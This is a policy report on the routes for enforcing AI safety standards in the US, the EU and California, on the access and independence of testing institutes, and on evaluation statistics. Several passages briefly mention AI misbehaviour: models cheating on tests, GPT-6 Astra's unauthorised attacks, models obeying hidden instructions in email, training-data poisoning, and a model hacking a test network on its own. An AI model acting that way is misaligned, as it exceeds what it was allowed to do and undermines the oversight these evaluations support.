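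The FTC's AI cases so far have mostly concerned performance. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that independent tests had found it to be 53% accurate. The final order, in August 2025, barred the company from making such claims without evidence. State officials can act too. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which had told hospitals that its software for summarising patient records made fewer than one severe error in 100,000. That year the SEC, the financial regulator, fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. SEC enforcement will become more relevant to safety if OpenAI and Anthropic go public and describe their safeguards to shareholders.

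This route works best on precise claims. If the insurer's website promised that outside experts tested its chatbot every quarter, a missing report would show that the claim was false. An official would have great trouble disproving a vaguer claim, such as that the insurer "uses the NIST framework", because NIST lets a firm choose which parts to use. Companies can therefore reduce their legal risk by making vaguer promises or none. Enforcement also depends on who is in office. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an earlier order against the AI writing service Rytr, citing President Trump's AI Action Plan.

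### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

A safe harbour gives a legal defence to firms that follow a named standard, so it rewards firms, whereas the routes so far punish them. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of practices, including AI designed to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and a firm may face a penalty of up to $200,000 for a violation it can't fix. A firm can defend itself by showing that it found the violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile, which supplements the main NIST framework, or with another recognised framework.

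Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the NIST profile, so NIST's staff can change what a Texas firm must do to qualify without the legislature's approval. This keeps the law up to date, but it gives an agency that writes advice some of the influence of a regulator. The incentive to follow the profile is fairly weak, because most of the bans cover only intentional conduct, and few companies set out to do what the law prohibits.

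Colorado's more ambitious 2024 AI law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. A firm that found and fixed a violation could have defended itself by showing that it followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Lawmakers first postponed the law to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one on automated decisions that takes effect in January 2027. The new law doesn't require a risk-management programme, so the old defence has lost most of its purpose. The 2024 requirements never took effect, but for more than a year they gave Colorado firms a reason to adopt NIST's framework.

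### Harmonised standards in the EU

The EU has a more formal system. Under its AI Act, high-risk systems must meet broad requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. These systems include software that screens job applicants or prices life and health insurance. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are turning the requirements into detailed harmonised standards. When they finish one, the European Commission assesses it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence otherwise.

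These rules would cover a system that priced the insurer's life policies, but probably not its claims chatbot. The insurer could ignore the standard and show in some other way that the pricing system was accurate enough, but it would have to devise its own argument and hope that an official accepted it. Makers of certain biometric systems must also pay an outside body to assess a system if they have not applied harmonised standards. Most firms will sensibly follow the standard, even though it is voluntary.

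The system can't work until the standards exist. The Commission asked for them in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the first draft did not reach public enquiry until that October. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. Without the standards, companies would have had no agreed way to show that they complied, and a company that guessed wrong about the requirements might have had to rebuild its product when the standards arrived. Because the standards were late, EU lawmakers postponed the rules to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

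Access to harmonised standards is also a problem, because standards bodies usually sell them. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that an overriding public interest justified free access to four harmonised standards, because such standards form part of EU law. A firm that must follow a standard to get a legal benefit has a strong claim to read it for free.

### The EU code for general-purpose AI

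The Commission can act sooner against developers of general-purpose models. Their duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The 2025 Code of Practice gives these developers a way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and requires signatories to write a framework for severe risks, test their models against it, send the AI Office a report on each model and report serious incidents. The Act lets developers rely on the code until there is a harmonised standard, though only a harmonised standard can give them a presumption of conformity.

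Most large developers signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Act still binds both companies, and the Commission warned that developers outside the code could expect more requests for information. A company that refuses to sign takes on extra work and loses goodwill, but it faces a large fine only if it breaks the Act.

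### California's disclosure law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, holds companies to their own promises. It requires developers that train the largest models and have revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

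The law does not set the thresholds in a framework, and a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This gives a cautious legal department an argument for promising less. A company that pledges to pause training at a certain level of danger now has a legal duty to do so, but it would have hardly any duty if it had only pledged to "consider appropriate measures."

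In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company had rated as High risk for cyberattacks, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Under SB 53, the interpretation of that wording could determine whether OpenAI had broken the law, not only whether it had kept its word. No penalty is known to have followed.

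*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a response to a dilemma in which lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may leave the public unprotected. The law lets companies design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, requires them to disclose their evidence, and leaves public bodies to check it. The resulting information should help lawmakers write better rules later.

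So far, California relies more on trusting AI developers than on verifying what they report. Ziosi and colleagues want the state to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research. Officials still have to decide how detailed a framework should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and Illinois added the independent audits that California left out. One of the report's contributors now works for the California office that receives the incident reports, and others have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI.

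### The order of 2 June 2026

After Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials in April, Kevin Hassett, one of President Trump's economic advisers, suggested that the government approve AI models much as it approves medicines. Technology companies and other parts of the White House objected, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

The order Trump signed on 2 June was milder. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework built around the NSA's classified test of hacking ability. A developer could ask whether its unreleased model counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer could give the government up to 30 days' access before other "trusted partners" received the model, and could help choose those partners. Under the order,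 confidentiality and intellectual property rules would protect what the developer handed over.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under another clause, common in such orders, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that thought officials had violated the spirit of section 3(c) therefore couldn't sue based on the order alone.

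Much of the testing arrangement existed before the order. The US centre at NIST had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under public agreements, and in May it announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined. By then it had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to Lawfare. The order brought in the intelligence agencies and added a threshold that the public can't see.

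### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using the company's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone, as it explained that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

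The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. It said that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that if officials recalled every company's models for this reason, nearly all new releases would stop. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government did not publish evidence that it was serious.

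Anthropic lost its product, Fable, even though it had done roughly what the voluntary order asked of developers. The US government and UK AISI had both helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

The order's legal basis was shaky. Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for certain exports, and has often done so for computer chips bound for China. Just Security called the breadth of this order unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet the ban applied to all foreigners. It also questions whether using a chatbot is an export. A user in Paris receives answers, not the model's weights, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department could reply that rivals who collect enough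 of those answers can train their own models on them.

No court ruled on the question before the ban ended. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and on 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Access to Fable began to return the next day. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 was at first available only to US organisations and that the original warning came from researchers at Amazon.

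### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

On 26 June OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that officials had requested the limit and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the administration would approve customers case by case. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch.

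Officials sent a draft of the voluntary framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly proposed changes, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Officials finished the framework around the end of July. The White House then decided to show the final version only to participating companies, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. The decision added to concern in the industry that firms outside the briefings might not opt in because they knew too little about the framework, Semafor reported. The framework does not cover open models, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) gives this as a reason for its limited use against Chinese developers. Its demands therefore fall mainly on American companies that keep their weights private.

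Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the framework's text on 1 September. The group argues that the public deserves to know which companies take part and what the framework's legal authority is (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would withhold them all. One was a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

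### Whether this is licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now has a licensing system in all but name. He made the case in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), written for Lawfare, and the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out the reasoning. Officials decide which models need review, who gets early access and, in OpenAI's case, when the public may have the product, though no single step created this system. A company that has watched officials remove a competitor's models will treat a request as an order. Conner worries that a president could use this power to favour friends, for example by giving one political party early access to a model before an election.

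Critics on the right took a similar view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order in June as an involuntary system of prior approval, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

The order itself counts against this description, because it rules out licensing and lets companies decline to take part without penalty. CSIS considered it even less restrictive than an earlier draft. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), the International Center for Law & Economics praised the order for keeping review voluntary but warned that the process could turn into gatekeeping. An early analysis in Just Security predicted that courts would quickly block any compulsory scheme that Congress had not authorised.

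These assessments all predate the action against Anthropic, but defenders could extend the argument to cover it. Commerce used a separate export power against one company for 18 days, in response to a specific security report. OpenAI agreed to a request and received permission for a full launch 12 days later. A true licensing system would require every developer to apply before every release and would punish those that didn't. Even Conner's organisation accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

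The defenders are right about the text of the order, but the critics describe more accurately how a large American developer has to behave. If OpenAI had refused the government's request, it would have risked the treatment Anthropic had just received. "Licensing" is in one way too generous a term, because licence applicants can normally read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. Of the enforcement routes, only this kind of pressure can stop a release within hours. But it is a bad way to enforce a standard, because companies can't prepare for requirements that officials haven't written down or won't show them.

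The table sets out who can enforce each route and what had happened by early December 2026.

| Route | Who enforces it | Against whom | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and purchasing | Buyers; the US Justice Department for false claims | Suppliers | MORSECORP settled over NIST security rules; no known case on an AI safety standard |
| Insurance | Insurance companies | Policyholders | No known dispute over an AI safety standard |
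| Negligence | Injured people, through the courts | Developers and adopting firms | Air Canada lost; *Garcia* settled |
| Deception law | FTC, SEC and state attorneys general | Firms that make false claims | Workado, Pieces Technologies and two investment advisers |
| Safe harbour in Texas | State attorney general | Developers and adopting firms | None known to have tested the NIST defence |
| EU harmonised standards | National authorities | Suppliers and users of high-risk systems | None, since the rules do not yet apply |
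| EU general-purpose AI code | European Commission, under the AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | No known fine |
| SB 53 in California | State attorney general | Large frontier developers | Public accusation against OpenAI; no known penalty |
| US government pressure | White House and Commerce Department | American frontier developers | Anthropic withdrew two models; OpenAI limited GPT-5.6; Legion Legaltech sued over the export order |

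## Whether testing institutes have enough access and independence

The White House also put pressure on the institutes that test AI models. The case for letting institutes lead on standards assumes that they can see the models and that neither developers nor politicians can change what they report. Events in 2026 cast some doubt on both assumptions.

### What the agreements provide

The US centre has agreements with five developers. It signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The agreements let the centre evaluate models before and after release and carry out related research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

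Developers often give the centre a version of a model with weaker safeguards or none. This is valuable because if a chatbot refuses to discuss nerve agents, testers learn little about what information it could provide, and a criminal who gets past the refusals will have access to all of it. Ordinary customers can't get such a version, so testers without an agreement would first have to break the safeguards.

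By February 2024, UK AISI had begun testing models before their release. Late that year it worked with the US institute to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It also helps both companies make their models more secure. In 2025 it published research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The research suggested that attackers could corrupt a model through its training data more easily than experts had believed.

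NIST announced the May agreements without publishing their text, so outsiders don't know how many days a developer must allow for testing, whether the developer can change a report, or what happens if it holds back a particular model. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department removed its own announcement from its website within a week. Officials did not immediately explain why, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

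The terms of access matter because "access" can mean very different things. Before Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model, METR (2026) had ten working days to run a few tests of the model's ability to do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Readers can decide how much weight to give METR's conclusions because it disclosed these terms, but they can't do so for an institute that keeps its terms secret.

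### The dispute over British access

On 9 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that UK AISI did not get the model before its release, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The US government was already influencing who got the most capable models early. In August, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed official approval for their lists of early partners.

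On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity, and that a British official confirmed Politico's report the next day. A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official explained the request by saying "because they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

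It is reasonable to argue that the US should go first, because a model that is very good at finding security flaws will find them in American hospitals and power stations, and it is safer if few people have the model before engineers fix those flaws. But the claim about past policy is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's earlier access to Anthropic's models, unless US agencies had finished with those models sooner. The request also went against the spirit of the two institutes' April 2024 agreement to test models jointly and share access to them.

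Even a short wait can rule out British testing before launch. If US agencies take 30 days and the company launches its model on day 31, British testers get it on the same day as everyone else. They can still publish what they find, but the company can no longer fix a problem before launch.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give UK AISI early access without upsetting the White House, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The two newspaper reports came 17 days apart, but the disruption probably lasted longer, since Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1 by 9 September. The exact dates of the request and the reversal are unclear.

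No law changed during the dispute. The White House made a request, Anthropic appears to have complied, and UK AISI had no right to object because its access had always depended on the companies' goodwill. The reversal allowed companies to share models again but did not require them to. The White House's request was also the second American restriction in four months that could affect British testers, after the June export ban, which covered all foreign nationals.

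A British law could solve only part of this problem. Parliament could ban the sale of untested models in Britain, as some advocates of statutory powers would like, but it could not make an American company defy its own government. The company might also respond to a ban by launching later in Britain or not at all.

### Political direction in Washington

The US centre is less likely to lose access, because few American developers would now refuse a request from their own government, but the centre has little protection from that government.

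When the AI Safety Institute became CAISI in 2025, the administration shifted its mission from safety towards standards and coordination with industry. Observers expected it to focus on speeding up AI, but it kept testing models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The later renaming to CAISSI is much weaker evidence of political interference in testing than the 2025 change, because President Trump's order applied across the government. Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, describes a similar rush to change names at NASA.

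The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, took the job in April 2026, but officials reportedly pushed Burns out after four days. Chris Fall took over but resigned within a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director.

In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while the government implemented that month's executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Wall Street Journal's account of the decision. Cairncross's office later made the request about UK AISI. It has also refused to release key documents on the government's voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing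 Framework*.

Some Republicans objected to the pause. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) contains a letter from the North Carolina senator asking the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible. Budd argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the centre's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helps businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

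The centre had still not resumed by November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said its staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could tone down findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the President could bring the centre more attention and money. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a result, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell if the reports are never published.

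Despite the pause, the centre has continued to publish guidance, and in July UK AISI published the two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3. The institutes found that the Chinese model was worse at hacking than the leading American closed models, a result the White House had little reason to suppress.

Institutes are sometimes justified in keeping findings secret, because a report explaining how a model broke into a widely used program could help criminals do the same. But an institute can usually leave out the dangerous details and still publish its main conclusion, so this risk is a weak argument for withholding every report.

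UK AISI has been freer to publish, but it is part of a government department, and ministers narrowed its remit in 2025. The British government also wants investment from the companies the institute tests, so ministers may not welcome critical reports on them. In July 2025, the government signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered both possible investment in AI infrastructure and closer cooperation with UK AISI.

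### Money and staff

ABC News reports that the US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. That would put the British budget at about $80 million. The US centre's funding has not grown since 2024, although it now has agreements with five developers, up from two.

A small budget can distort even an honest institute's results. UK AISI has found that AI agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. An agent that fails to break into a network with $10 of computing power might succeed with $1,000 of it. An institute that can afford only the $10 test may report that the agent is much less dangerous than it is.

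Institutes that lack money are also more tempted to rely on companies. FedScoop reported that CAISSI relied on Scale AI for DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Nothing suggests that Meta influenced the benchmark's questions, but CAISSI could avoid the doubt if it had the staff to write its own.

Institutes and developers also hire from the same small group of people. UK AISI's early recruits included leaders from DeepMind, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic in 2025.

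An institute could hardly do its job without people who have industry experience, because they know how developers work and where the weak points are likely to be. But a researcher who hopes to join a company soon has a reason not to embarrass it. Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules deal better with an official's shares than with their hopes of a future job. A long ban on joining a developer after leaving the institute would help, but it would probably put off many of the best candidates, who already accept lower pay to work for the government.

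### Unwelcome findings

The most direct evidence of independence is what an institute publishes about companies whose cooperation it needs. UK AISI's record is fairly good. Its July findings on cheating were unflattering to developers. It published its report on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks four days after Politico's story, when it had an especially strong reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

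The US centre's criticism of DeepSeek is weaker evidence of its independence, because the centre does not depend on DeepSeek for early access and an unfavourable report on a Chinese model suits an administration that wants American companies to win. A critical report on a model from Google or xAI would be a better test, but the June instruction makes one unlikely for now.

Even with UK AISI, the public sees only the reports that the institute decides to release. If it dropped one critical finding in five after a company complained, readers might not notice. Both institutes could reduce this doubt by listing every evaluation they complete, with unreleased models under code names, and giving a reason for each result they keep secret.

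### Testing against one's own standard

An institute that leads on standards may end up testing models against its own rules. The US centre is already close to doing this. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that the agency updated in September 2026, lists both testing and standards development among its work on AI. CAISSI's draft guidance on uplift explains to others how to measure some of the dangers that the centre itself tests for.

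The main advantage of having one institute both test models and write the standards is that testers quickly notice when a rule doesn't work. Separate bodies would also have to compete for the few people who understand frontier models. Combining the two jobs is not unusual in government. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, crash-tests cars, publishes the results and writes the national safety standards.

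The disadvantage is that the institute may find it hard to admit a mistake. Suppose the final guidance on uplift recommends giving volunteers an hour's practice with the model. CAISSI follows it and finds that a model gives novices almost no help with a dangerous task. A university then gives its volunteers a week's practice and finds that the model helps them a great deal. To accept the university's result, CAISSI would have to admit that its test and its guidance were both wrong, so its staff would be tempted to look for faults in the university's study.

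American aviation offers a precedent for separating such roles. In the 1970s Congress took the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, out of the Department of Transportation because investigators might need to blame the department's own rules or officials. To its credit, UK AISI publicly examined an incident in its own testing in October 2026, but an outside investigator would have been freer to criticise the institute.

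Having the same institute write standards and test against them is fairly safe while institutes publish only advice on methods, since other laboratories can use a different method and publish a different answer. It would be much more dangerous if a government used an institute's threshold to block a release, because the developer would then face a single body that had written the rule, run the test and interpreted the result. A regulator should set the threshold, a separate body should hear appeals, and the institute should do the measuring.

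Until then, the British and American institutes could check each other's results by independently repeating a sample of the tests. Both would need early access to the same models, and the US centre would need permission to publish any disagreement.

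## What an institute's test can tell an adopting firm

Even if an institute had early access to every model and could publish freely, an adopting firm would still have a lot to work out. For example, doctors at a small clinic who use an AI tool to listen to consultations and draft the notes want to know how often it will record the wrong dose.

On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers reviewed its security and did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing power, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody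 was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Governments need to know this to protect power stations and decide how urgently to act. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

The clinic should pay attention too, since it could be attacked. An earlier test may be more relevant to it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Chinese model completed a 32-step attack on an easier simulated network in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. Many clinics have networks like that, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model.

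None of this answers the doctors' question. Even if the note-taking tool ran on GPT-6.2 Astra, a test of the model's ability to break into networks would not measure how often the tool confuses 15 milligrams with 50.

### The model, the product and its use

Testers can examine a model, a product built on the model, or the product in one firm's daily work. The clinic's supplier rents a language model from a developer, then adds speech recognition, instructions for laying out a note, and perhaps a filter for obvious errors. The clinic uses the tool with its patients, and its doctors are supposed to check every draft.

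| Object of the test | At the clinic | Risks that appear at this level | Who is best placed to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that the supplier rents | Help with hacking or weapons, invented facts, obedience to hidden instructions | Developers and institutes |
| Product | The note-taking tool | Misheard drug names, leaks of patient data, new errors after a change of model | The supplier and specialist testers |
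| Product in one firm's work | The tool in this clinic's consultations | Errors with local accents or unusual patients, doctors who stop checking drafts | The clinic, probably with outside help |

A model can summarise a transcript perfectly and still produce a dangerous note if the speech recognition got the dose wrong. A good product can do harm if tired doctors approve its drafts unread. But a careful doctor may catch nearly all the errors that looked alarming in a test of the product.

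Bad results on a model probably carry over to products built on it more reliably than good ones. If an institute finds that a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in an email, any product that lets the model read email starts with that weakness, and the supplier has to add protection. A good result is easier to undo. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests testing a system again after significant changes, such as adding web search or training it further for a particular field. Suppliers often make such changes, so a clinic's tool may behave quite differently from the model the institute tested.

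In that 2024 document, UK AISI said the science was too young for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe. It also warned against making strong claims from automated tests alone, because such tests do not mirror real use. In its own tests, it had found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a hacking result must be an even poorer guide to how well the model handles clinical notes than to how well it does other kinds of hacking.

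The science has advanced since 2024, but this problem remains. The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran weekly sessions in which staff used frontier AI to look for flaws in the government's public code, with help from UK AISI. The centre's *When AI leaves the lab* says that a model with a high benchmark score may still be poor at finding and fixing real flaws, even though the benchmark and the job both concern computer security.

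In a pilot called ARIA, NIST (2025) combined model testing, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and field testing. It collected both experts' judgements and the impressions of the people who tried the systems. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* contrasts this with NIST's earlier evaluations, which concentrated on accuracy, bias and particular technical abilities. Field testing comes closest to the clinic's situation, though it uses volunteers rather than the clinic's own doctors, who may be tired when they use the system.

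### Easy cases and hard cases

A test can use exactly the right kind of task and still mislead a firm whose cases are harder. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model writes a correct note for 99% of easy consultations, such as a repeat prescription, and for 70% of hard ones, such as a patient with five conditions who speaks through an interpreter. An institute tests it on a set in which 90% of the consultations are easy. The model's score is

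0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 70% = 96.1%.

The clinic mainly treats elderly people, and half of its consultations are hard. Its doctors can expect

0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 70% = 84.5%.

The clinic would therefore see errors in 15.5% of its notes, about four times the 3.9% in the institute's test, even though the model is the same and nobody has made a mistake.

If the institute published separate scores for easy and hard cases, the clinic could do the second calculation itself with a rough guess at its own mix of cases. It can't do that with a single average. For a buyer, a breakdown by type of case is probably more useful than a larger test with one overall score.

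The clinic could also test the tool on a random sample of its own consultations. For a score of p on n cases, the standard 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If the clinic measured 84.5% on 100 notes, the margin would be about 7.1 percentage points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be between 77% and 92%. With 500 notes, the margin would fall to about 3.2 points, for a range of 81% to 88%.

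The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of notes, so marking five times as many cuts it by only a little more than half. At ten minutes a note, a doctor would need about 17 hours to mark 100 notes and about 83 to mark 500. Even the larger test could easily miss rare but dangerous errors. If the tool recorded a dangerous dose in one note out of 1,000, there would be about a 61% chance that none of the 500 notes contained one.

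### Two kinds of accuracy

The right margin also depends on what a score is meant to describe. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all the similar questions the testers might have chosen.

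Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions 20 times each, and the model gets 85 of them right every time and 15 wrong every time. Its benchmark accuracy is 85%, with practically no uncertainty. But the tester has tried only 100 questions, so the margin of error on generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on similar questions outside the test, is about 7 points, and more repetitions won't reduce it. A tester who wrongly treated the 2,000 answers as independent would report a margin of 1.6 points.

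Keller and colleagues want testers to choose a statistical model for their results and disclose its assumptions, so that readers know which kind of accuracy a score measures and how the tester calculated the margin of error. NIST notes in *New Report*, its summary of the work, that two AI models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A firm that paid extra for the higher scorer might find that the model's lead disappeared on a new set of similar questions.

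A generalized linear mixed model estimates each AI model's capability and each question's difficulty at the same time. In a trial using the results of 22 AI models on three well-known benchmarks, it often gave narrower margins of error than simpler methods. However, it needs more assumptions about the questions, and a tester has to check that these are reasonable.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for AI models. The consultations a doctor considers hard may therefore not be the ones that are hard for the tool, so the clinic would do better to look at where the tool actually fails.

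In the other result, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of problems. On word problems about simple tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On logic problems, their answers to the same question varied more from one attempt to the next. If the clinic's tool made mistakes of the first type, staff could learn which consultations to check most carefully. If it made mistakes of the second type, they could have the tool write each note twice and look for differences.

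Generalized accuracy measures performance only on questions like those in the test. No statistical method can turn a score on science questions into an error rate for consultations.

### American evaluations of Chinese models

The US centre's most detailed public results concern Chinese open-weight models. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It compared the model with three American ones. In July it tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, with many of the same benchmarks, and published the results in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Some of the scores were:

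| Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 39% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% | 42% |
| Fixing real software faults | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% | 91% |
| School competition mathematics | 100% | 97% | 99% |

By DeepSeek's own figures, its model was about as good as two American models that were then two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and some were private, so DeepSeek could not have trained its model on those questions. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on CAISI's private programming test the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Checking a seller's claims may be the most useful thing an institute can do for a buyer,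 because few buyers could afford to do it themselves.

CAISI estimated the gap between models using item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI put abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

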